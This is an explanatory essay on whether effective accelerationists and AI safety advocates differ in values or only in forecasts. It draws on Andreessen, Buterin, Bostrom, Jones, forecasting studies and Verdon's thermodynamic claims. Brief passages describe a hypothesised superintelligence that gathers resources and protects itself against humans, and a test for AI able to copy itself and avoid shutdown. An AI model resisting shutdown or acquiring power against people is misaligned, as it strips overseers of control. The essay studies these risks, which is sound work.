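# Do effective accelerationists and AI safety advocates share values and differ only on forecasts?

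## Who are the two camps, and what would it mean for them to share values?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to grow faster, and they want markets rather than governments to steer it. AI safety advocates think advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and they want measures to prevent this, ranging from safety research to a worldwide ban. The dispute is mostly about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Some people whose views fall between the two camps say both want the same flourishing future and disagree only about how dangerous AI is. Others think the two sides want different futures.

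### Origins and membership

A Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he admits that the announcement was partly a joke. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk. In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had adopted the label.

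E/acc has no membership list or agreed programme. In an informal Twitter poll, its supporters split about evenly between the political left and right. Its founders reject the charge that they oppose alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue what its makers or users intend. The New Atlantis reports that Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, called such work valuable "reliability engineering" and added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

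The safety side is at least as mixed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, who were building such systems, signed a statement warning of extinction from AI. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark later divided safety advocates into those who would race to superintelligence "safely" and those who would not race at all. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to him, calls that division counterproductive. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts the division and complains that those who would race hold most of the money and influence in effective altruism. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, finds "vast disagreement" among safety advocates.

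Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the far end of the safety camp, arguing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

Many people who want AI soon never use the e/acc label. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks two papers for "AI accelerationism", a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. One is by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The other is by Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to start the worry about AI risk. A person's label is therefore weak evidence of what they value.

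### Forecasts, values and trust

Disagreements about forecasts concern what will happen, such as how likely AI is to cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe (a person's estimate of this is their "p(doom)") and whether delay would make it less likely. People can agree on the first question and disagree on the second. For example, two people can both put p(doom) at 20% while one thinks five more years of safety research would halve it and the other thinks those years would achieve nothing.

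A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. Someone who wants economic growth because it ends poverty treats growth as an instrumental value, a means to something else, while someone who would want growth to continue with no human left to enjoy it treats it as a terminal value. These two people could agree about every future event and still disagree about which future is better, so no forecast could settle their argument.

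Someone would have to enforce a pause on AI, which raises the question of whom to trust with that power. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discussed this in a 2024 interview with Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, whose essay on technology had won praise from both camps. Wiblin suspected that the public argument over whether rogue AI is a real technical risk was driven mainly by how far people trust authority. He traced his own fairly trusting outlook to a childhood in well-governed Australia, and Buterin replied that he came from Russia. People who most fear a surveillance state will resist any plan to put computing power under central control, which gives them a motive to doubt the risk that would justify it.

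Whether people trust a government with such power depends partly on their forecast of what it would do and partly on a value judgment about how bad it is to live under control, even when those in control behave well.

To tell disagreements about values from disagreements about forecasts, it helps to ask whether the two camps would choose the same policy if they accepted the same forecasts. Those forecasts have to include how governments and companies will behave, or a difference in trust will look like a difference in values.

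### A worked example

Let a good human future be worth 1. Let p be the chance that AI displaces humanity, and let s be the worth of a world with AIs and no humans. Building now is worth (1 − p) + ps. If waiting halves p but loses a share c of all value, waiting is worth (1 − c) × [(1 − p/2) + ps/2].

| p | s | c | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.990 | 0.975 | Build now |
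| 10% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.900 | 0.931 | Wait |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.970 | Build now |
| 10% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.855 | Build now |

With s = 0 and c = 0.02, waiting is the better policy once p exceeds about 3.9%. The people in the first two rows have identical values but choose opposite policies, only because one expects a 1% risk and the other a 10% risk. This is the pattern the "only forecasts" view describes.

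In the third row p is still 10%, but this person thinks a world of AIs would be worth four fifths as much as a good human one. Losing humanity would then mean losing only a fifth of the value, so the risk has to reach about 19.6% before waiting is the better choice. The number s is mainly a value, but it also depends on a forecast, since people may disagree about whether such AIs would be conscious or lead lives worth having.

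The cost of delay, c, is harder to classify because it combines forecasts about medicine and the length of the delay with a judgement about how present lives weigh against later ones. A person who gives all future generations equal weight may think that a decade's delay loses almost nothing, because the future is so long. A person who counts only people now alive will see a large loss if superintelligence would cure ageing, because many of them will die waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population each year. If nearly all the value in the lives of people now alive would come after the transition, c = 0.02 corresponds to a delay of two and a half years and c = 0.10 to one of about thirteen.

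The assumption that waiting halves the risk matters as much as any of this. If waiting removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold in the first two rows would rise from 3.9% to about 17%. Distrust of the body enforcing the delay has a similar effect. In the second row, building now is the better choice if the chance that this body becomes a lasting tyranny, an outcome with zero value, is above about 3.3%.

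In this test, agreement on policy at a very low or very high forecast is only weak evidence of shared values. With c = 0.02, the person with s = 0 and the person with s = 0.8 both build at p = 1% and both wait at p = 50%. They choose differently only when p is between 3.9% and 19.6%.

Wiblin made much the same point about thresholds to Buterin. He said the benefits of speed far outweigh the risk if it is one in a thousand, but carrying on would be "completely crazy" if it is one in two. He found the answer unclear between 1% and 10%. Wiblin's own estimate was about 10% and Buterin's was 8% or 9%, which Wiblin called an almost "maximally inconvenient" probability.

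### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have modeled this trade-off more fully. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagines a planner who can run a powerful AI for as long as she likes. Each year of use makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g and carries a probability δ of ending humanity. The planner should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches g/δ. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption, because it is valued at around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year.

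Suppose that g is 10% and δ is 1%, Jones's illustrative figures. The planner then runs the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ = 1 (log utility), the value of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. When γ = 2, the value of life rises linearly with consumption, so consumption has to grow by only 57%. This takes four and a half years and brings a total risk of 4%.

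A change in the forecast can matter just as much. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk when AI is adopted, and is used to calculate the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the death rate, which raises the average lifespan to 200 years.

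| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth adds little for people who already live well. The ceiling does not apply to longer lives, which Jones describes as being "in the same units" as extinction risk because both are about chances of dying.

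In the first column, two planners with the same forecasts, who both care only about human welfare, accept risks of 35% and 4.9% because they disagree about how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already comfortable. People who would still disagree if they shared forecasts can therefore differ over something much milder than whether humanity should be replaced. They can even differ only in their circumstances. In Jones's model, poor people should accept a bigger gamble than rich people with the same preferences, because they gain more from extra consumption.

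Concern for later generations does not always favour caution either. When Jones lowers the rate at which the planner discounts the future, the acceptable risk in the infinite-consumption case with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also lengthens lives, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because later generations would live longer too.

These cutoffs depend on the assumption that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones grants that many people would reject this and want lower cutoffs. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to cover pauses and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found cases where pausing is best.

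### Timing for people now alive

Bostrom focuses on the effects of waiting and counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97.1%, since (1 − 0.971) × 1,400 is about 40. This cutoff depends heavily on the medical forecast. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the cutoff would be 33.3%.

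The best launch dates look less reckless than the cutoff for a "now or never" choice, which doesn't settle when to launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. If safety work makes no progress, waiting has no benefit, and at a 50% risk the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. But if people discount future years of life at 3% a year, the best choice in that last case is never to launch, even though the forecasts are the same and only the degree of impatience has changed.

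The best launch date also varies from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, and the old and the sick may not live to see a late one. Bostrom adds that people's stated opinions may not match these interests, since an old person may care more about a grandchild's prospects than about their own.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the arrival of AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, because researchers could then study the real system. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Trust also affects his view of a pause. He warns that one could push the work into military programmes, or require an enforcement apparatus that drifts towards totalitarian rule. He worries less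 about the leading developer voluntarily slowing down and using up its lead, because that requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up.

Häggström reads this as a case for rushing. One critic, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, predicted that people would quote it to support a vague sense that acceleration is desirable. Bostrom says in a note at the top of the LessWrong version that any judgement of which timeline is best all things considered would have to include other important factors.

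The largest of those factors is how much weight we give people not yet born. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that if future generations count fully, even very long delays can be worth accepting to lower the risk of extinction. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles.

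## How good is the case that only forecasts divide them?

If only forecasts divide the camps, accelerationists should want much the same future as safety advocates, and safety advocates should welcome most technology other than dangerous AI. Marc Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin each published an essay in late 2023 that bears on both points.

### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) calls markets and technology together a "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. He denies that this machine is anti-human and writes that it "serves us". He mostly hopes for ordinary human welfare, such as cheaper goods, medical cures and far more energy for everyone. He thinks the planet is underpopulated and wants 50 billion people or more, some of them on other planets. He writes that everything good is "downstream of growth", which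 makes growth mainly a means to other goods.

Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He holds that any slowing of AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". This accusation rests on both a forecast that AI will save more lives than it takes and a moral judgement that holding back a cure is as bad as killing. Someone who shared the judgement but expected AI to kill billions would accuse the people rushing to build it of murder.

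He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade campaign "against technology and against life" and lists its names, starting with "existential risk" and including "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "de-growth". His account of the people who hold these ideas supports both readings of the dispute. He promises to explain to them that their fears are unwarranted, as if they had made a bad forecast, but he also says that resentment has led them to hold "mistaken values". He asserts that people will always be the masters of technology, but he doesn't estimate the chance that they lose control of AI.

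Andreessen ends his manifesto with a list of "patron saints". It starts with Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, the e/acc founders, and includes Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek, Land and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who glorified war and later supported Fascism. A reading list is weak evidence of what someone values. Andreessen's praise of "aggression", risk and "leaps into the unknown" is stronger evidence, because a person who admires gambles may accept a higher chance of catastrophe than a cautious person with the same forecast.

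### What his critics accept

Andreessen had already defended AI in June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, arguing that an AI would not want to kill people because evolution had not shaped it to fight for survival. In a reply that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agreed that people exaggerate the dangers of misinformation and inequality from AI, that clumsy regulation would probably do harm, and that AI could bring abundance if researchers solved alignment. He objected that Andreessen had dismissed the possibility that people would fail to control models at least as capable as themselves.

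Another reply, *Why AI may not save the world*, comes from a private equity investor who is "MASSIVELY bullish on AI" and thinks it might let people live almost indefinitely. But he finds Andreessen's understanding of the technology superficial.

Both critics want what Andreessen says he wants but think he has misjudged the danger. The "only forecasts" view fits these three people well, though it fits less well with Andreessen's remark about mistaken values. Neither reply shows what other accelerationists want.

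### Buterin's common ground

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) answered the manifesto with a philosophy meant to appeal to several camps. He begins with the harm done by delaying technology. He presents a chart of life expectancy over the last century, which rises steeply overall despite dips during the two world wars and the Great Leap Forward. He thinks American drug regulators are far too willing to delay or block treatments. He also notes that fears about the limits to growth helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India. For these reasons he is "very uneasy" about arguments for slowing technology down.

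Buterin makes an exception for AI, which he calls a new type of mind that could become "the new apex species on the planet". He compares it to humans overtaking monkeys, multicellular life overtaking single cells, and the origin of life, whereas people who dismiss the danger usually class it with the printing press, the telephone and other inventions that frightened people and turned out well. He argues that a superintelligent AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, which could set it against humans, who use resources and might threaten it. He adds that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, while even a worst-case war or pandemic would probably leave some.

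Buterin proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Examples include rapid vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for checking facts. He thinks such technologies also protect freedom. If vaccines arrive fast enough, for instance, governments have less reason to impose mandates. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with a very decentralised government.

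Buterin tells e/acc supporters that d/acc is "a subspecies of e/acc", but more selective. He tells effective altruists that it is a re-branding of their own idea of differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. That idea is to advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. He thanks, among others, Nate Soares, who later co-wrote the case for a global ban on advanced AI, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, for their comments.

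People in both camps called the essay reasonable. habryka (2023), who posted it on LessWrong, agreed with much of it but had "conflicting feelings". Nielsen (2023), a scientist, praised it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* for taking safety seriously without treating it as the only goal. He shares Buterin's unease about slowing technology, but adds that progress sometimes means giving a technology up, as people did with asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

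### Monopoly and tyranny

Buterin also ran nine informal polls across three platforms. He asked whether people would rather have one company, government or multinational body monopolize highly advanced AI for ten years, or have everyone wait ten years for it. Most voters chose delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them.

Buterin admits that each poll was small. Nielsen points out that the polls drew on Buterin's followers, who tend to like alternatives to state-run money and could be expected to dislike central control. The polls also left out the option that e/acc supporters favour, open competition with no delay. A majority for delay over monopoly is therefore weak evidence of how many would choose delay over competition.

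The polls do fit a point Buterin made again in 2024, that fear of totalitarianism divides people as much as fear of AI does. Rulers have always needed many officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order, but Buterin thinks automated surveillance and robot armies could let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country. He fears that licensing AI companies might lower the risk of extinction while raising the risk of permanent dictatorship.

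### Where the common ground gives way

The common ground Buterin finds with accelerationists depends on a generous description of them. He says e/acc is fundamentally about appreciating the benefits of technological progress and wanting them sooner. That describes Andreessen's manifesto fairly well, but it leaves out the post-humanism that e/acc's founders express in their writings and that Buterin debated with Verdon in 2026. Buterin's agreement with people who love progress therefore doesn't show that he agrees with the founders.

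Buterin also makes a value claim that no forecast could settle. When he asked people to name a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, the most common answer by far was the Culture, the civilisation in Iain Banks's science fiction novels. Its humans live in comfort for about 400 years under the care of superintelligent Minds. Buterin rejects this future because the Minds make all the important decisions and the humans are "pets". He would rather people merge with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually by uploading their minds to computers.

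Buterin's objection to the Culture would hold even if nobody there died in a catastrophe. He and the people who chose the Culture could agree about exactly what life there would be like and still rank it differently, because he gives more weight to human agency. Nielsen, who also differs from Buterin, expects several kinds of posthumanity and suspects that they "may make a brighter star" than the humanity Buterin celebrates. These three preferences don't match the division between the two camps, since a cautious person and a hasty one could both want the Culture.

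Other objections to d/acc are about forecasts. Buterin draws optimism from how people dealt with smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer after years of living with the damage. He says one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes, provided people make a deliberate effort. Superintelligence may not allow a later fix, because the first failure could kill the people who would have made it.

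Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) found in *Why They Disagree* that this question was central to a disagreement between two guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep superintelligence under control permanently, said there is no second chance with an existential risk. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, expected capabilities to arrive gradually and good AI systems to counter bad ones. He also expected breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable.

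Buterin is closer to Yampolskiy on whether many competing AIs would keep one another in check. The market share of the leading software for running Ethereum fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it, and he doubts that markets would reduce a superintelligence's lead. Buterin writes that once one AI is far ahead, no force could restore the balance.

Nielsen's related concern about defence is that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he thinks the only workable protection may be never to discover them, and building defences would not prevent their discovery. He also notes that markets tend to undersupply public goods such as safety, and that Buterin does not say how to make safety profitable.

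The 2023 essay has no firm policy on superintelligence, which made it easier for both camps to welcome. But in January 2025 Buterin proposed legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI systems. In case that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to impose a global "soft pause" that would cut available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Someone who wants markets to set the pace of AI could accept everything d/acc recommends about vaccines and still oppose such a pause.

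### In favour of everything except AGI

Many safety advocates say they support nearly all technology except AGI or superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could well cause extinction, founded Balsa Research, a think tank that campaigns against restrictive shipping rules and works on housing and environmental permits. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that begins with the health and prosperity AI tools may bring, then calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

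Buterin holds a similar mix of views. He wants faster drug approval and thinks nuclear power is good for human flourishing, but he also asks whether the public might accept a ban on extremely advanced AI research that exempted biomedical AI.

These positions are evidence against the charge that fear of AI is a form of hostility to growth. Andreessen calls the failure to build civilian nuclear power perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime, and Buterin also supports nuclear power.

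An accelerationist can reply that opposing AGI outweighs supporting other technologies. If intelligence is the "ultimate engine of progress", as Andreessen writes, then a person who supports reactors and apartment blocks but opposes AGI has rejected the technology that matters most, because the accelerationist expects most cures and growth to come from it.

How much would be lost by making the exception depends on what less general AI can do. If specialised systems could cure most diseases, a ban on AGI would give up little, and both camps could keep most of what they want. We would lose a great deal if the cures require AGI. That part of the reply is a forecast, but another part is about trust. Andreessen believes the precautionary principle, the rule that new technologies must be shown to be safe before they are used, would have blocked nearly all progress since fire. Someone with that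 view of history will doubt that regulators would stop at AGI.

### Can evidence bring the forecasts together?

If the camps differ only on forecasts, new evidence and patient discussion should bring them closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, tested this through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement.

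The study had 22 participants. The 11 worried about AI were experts recommended by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts. None of them took part as e/acc members. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

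The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answer to this and related questions.

| Question | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant thinking work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
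| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The two groups' estimates hardly changed, and some of the change had little to do with the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

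Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

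A crux can matter a great deal to one person and still close little of the gap between the two sides. In an example from the report, a worried person puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a one in five chance of a reassuring result. That result would lower the estimate to 6.2%, but the more likely outcome is that it doesn't appear, which would raise the estimate to 29.7%.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. Worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AI systems seeking power. Faster progress in AI would not necessarily bring them together, because many measures of capability had little bearing on their disagreement. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament found that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated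 near-term AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that later occurred.

Sceptics and worried participants reasoned differently in reaching their forecasts. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. Worried participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. These disagreements are about how to forecast, but they may last as long as a conflict of values would.

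The sceptics' comments also weaken the link between forecasts and policy. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ depending on whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%. So people with very low estimates of the risk do not automatically want AI built as fast as possible.

The later study, by Koçak and colleagues, covered far more people. It used several language models to extract guests' arguments about AI from Lex Fridman podcast episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk, the researchers compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. They looked for the "root" disagreements in each pair, the ones that would remain if the speakers resolved all their others. Claims about causes made up 40.1% of these root disagreements and forecasts 25.7%. Value judgements made up 11.1%, less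 than their 16.6% share of the premises in the arguments.

Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a conflict over values might not show up in a transcript. The models tried to fill in missing premises, and 42.5% of the value judgements they recorded were implied rather than stated. The method can also detect disputes about values. When Koçak and colleagues compared two guests' views on AI companions, every disagreement stemmed from a dispute over whether comfort from an artificial partner is as good as human connection.

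Koçak and colleagues say the adversarial collaboration by Rosenberg and colleagues also concluded that differences over AI risk are not mainly moral, but it supports that conclusion less strongly than they suggest. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed about a probability and then asked what explained the disagreement, so they were likely to find differences in forecasting. They noted that some participants might not regard AI displacing humans as a bad outcome, but they did not ask in their headline question how bad it would be.

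The podcast study has a similar limit. It classifies guests as optimists or pessimists, which puts LeCun, who regards extinction as unacceptable, in the same group as any guest who would be content for AI to replace humanity. A few such guests would barely affect an average over thousands of pairs.

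## What do e/acc's writings and debates show that its founders value?

E/acc's founders have written down what they want, which an average over many podcast guests can't reveal. Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, announced the movement in May 2022. Two months later, he and Bayeslord wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which derives a theory of what is good from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Verdon has since defended their ideas in interviews and in long debates with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, and with Vitalik Buterin.

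### The argument from physics

Free energy is energy that can still do work, like the energy in sunlight or sugar. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of atoms fit what we observe, and it rises when free energy turns into waste heat.

Verdon begins with "dissipative adaptation", an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. When an outside source keeps pushing energy through matter, the matter may settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and releasing it as heat. Verdon takes this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

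Verdon then treats life, minds and markets as cases of this process. In his account, living things copy themselves because more copies use up more free energy. Intelligence lets an animal find resources by spotting patterns within its own lifetime, whereas evolution takes many generations. He supposes that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. He calls companies and states "meta-organisms" and regards capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to the most useful ones.

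Verdon's case for free markets relies on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which links the speed of adaptation to variety. If half of an economy consists of firms growing at 2% a year and half of firms growing at 6%, the average growth rate is 4%, and it rises as the faster firms become a larger share. By Fisher's theorem, it rises at a rate equal to the variance of the growth rates, here 0.04 percentage points a year. If every firm grew at 4%, the average would never rise. He concludes that heavy regulation slows progress by reducing variety, and that no central authority understands a complex economy well enough to steer it.

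These are all claims about how the world works, but the *Notes* also recommend action. Verdon writes that e/acc should help the process accelerate as well as acknowledge it. He describes this as following the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

### How much the physics supports

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, checks Verdon's claims against England's paper. It finds no error in England's derivation but concludes that e/acc's claims go far beyond it.

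England built on a 1999 result by the physicist Gavin Crooks. If a process releases an amount of entropy ΔS into its surroundings, then

P(process runs backwards) / P(process runs forwards) = e^(−ΔS)

with entropy in units of Boltzmann's constant. For example, a 170-gram billiard ball rolling at two metres a second leaves about a third of a joule of heat in the table when friction stops it. The odds of that heat flowing back and setting the ball rolling again are one in a number with more than 36 billion billion digits. Matter that reaches an arrangement by releasing a lot of heat therefore tends to get stuck there.

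England's equation compares two arrangements that the same matter might reach. Other things being equal, an arrangement is more likely if:

- it is closer to thermal equilibrium, the state in which no more heat flows between it and its surroundings;
- the matter can easily get back from it to where it started, because the route has few difficult steps;
- the routes to it release more heat on average;
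- the amount of heat released varies little between routes.

Verdon's argument works only if the release of heat outweighs everything else, and the equation doesn't guarantee that. A tree sealed in with its soil behind a barrier that only light and heat can cross gains no advantage from releasing heat, because bare soil would turn the same sunlight into heat at about the same rate. The tree eventually dies and rots. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth does and has no life. Whether life appears depends on the details of a planet's chemistry, which a biologist would still have to study.

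The equation also applies only where an outside source does work on the system. The Sun does this for Earth, but as far as anyone knows, nothing does it for the universe as a whole, so England's result can't show which of the universe's futures are more likely.

Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast a change happens. At ordinary pressures graphite is more stable than diamond, yet diamonds last for billions of years because they turn into graphite so slowly. A real tendency towards intelligent life could likewise take longer to have its effect than the universe remains habitable. Such a tendency would give no reason to build superintelligence this decade rather than next century.

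### From what happens to what is good

Even if the universe did tend towards growth, we would still have to decide whether we want it. The LessWrong essay notes that nature had a "penchant for infant death", which people fought. It adds that someone thrown from an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If humanity can choose whether to accelerate, any universal tendency towards growth can't be very strong.

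A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if the doctor were right about all the chemistry, that would not give her a reason to die.

Verdon's values enter his argument where his wording changes. In the early steps, matter turns free energy into entropy, but in the sentence about the "will of the universe", civilisations turn free energy into "utility". Unlike entropy, which physicists can measure, utility depends on someone's judgement of what is useful. A process can also produce a lot of entropy and be useful to nobody. For example, throwing a stock of nutrients into an ordinary black hole produces more entropy than any number of generations of bacteria could produce by eating it.

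Verdon has a better argument, which he shortens to "accelerate or die". He says that species, companies and cultures that stop adapting lose out to those that keep adapting, so anyone who wants to be part of the future has to keep up. A safety advocate could accept the logic of this instrumental argument, but it persuades only people who also expect to survive acceleration.

### Life beyond biology

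The *Notes* also contain statements of value that don't depend on physics. Verdon writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and contrasts it with transhumanism, which seeks to improve human beings through technology. He says that "parts of e/acc", citing himself as an example, are post-humanists, which leaves room for supporters who disagree with him.

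He calls it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path, and predicts that people will come to see that view as they now see geocentrism, the belief that everything revolves around the Earth. But geocentrism was a factual mistake that astronomers corrected by observation, and no observation could show that a parent is wrong to care more about her children than about a more intelligent machine.

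Other passages that sound like post-humanism are partly forecasts. Verdon writes that consciousness and intelligence must move to non-biological forms to spread to the stars. Someone who cares only about humans could agree that bodies like ours will never cross interstellar space and still want humans to flourish on Earth. Verdon also argues that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared evolutionary forks. That gives humans good reason to be glad of past forks, but it is less reassuring about the next one, since nearly all of those ancestral species are extinct.

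Verdon says there is no need to worry about "zombies", highly intelligent systems with no consciousness, because conscious intelligences would outcompete them. This reassurance makes sense only if consciousness matters to him. If he cared only about energy capture, a galaxy of efficient zombies would be no cause for worry. The reassurance also depends heavily on an unproven prediction, since the best self-replicator might have no consciousness. Verdon would then have to choose between growth and consciousness, and the *Notes* don't rank the two.

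### What Verdon has said since

Verdon's posts on Twitter, now X, are weak evidence of what he values, and his long interviews are a better guide. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes one post: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." Verdon has since explained that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character". He thought the platform rewarded extremes, so he took the position opposite the AI safety movement's to create a counterweight, regardless of where his own views fell.

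AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024) transcribes a Twitter conversation recorded in February 2024, in which Verdon said that e/acc measures progress by the "scope and scale of civilization" and that he was fighting for "the betterment of humankind". He expected a free economy to converge on the cultures and technologies that both benefit people most and bring the most growth. If human benefit and growth always go together, he never has to say which one is the goal. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the technology investor Joe Lonsdale likewise presented e/acc as compatible with religion and other ethical systems.

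Verdon was more direct in 2026, when the physicist Steve Hsu and two documentary makers interviewed him. He said that a civilisation's intelligence is the energy it uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each unit of energy, and called having more intelligence "the ultimate good". He wants to judge a civilisation by how much free energy it captures and how long it lasts. When critics ask why he wants to maximise suffering, he replies that suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics. He considers pleasure and pain noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to survive, and would rather measure survival directly.

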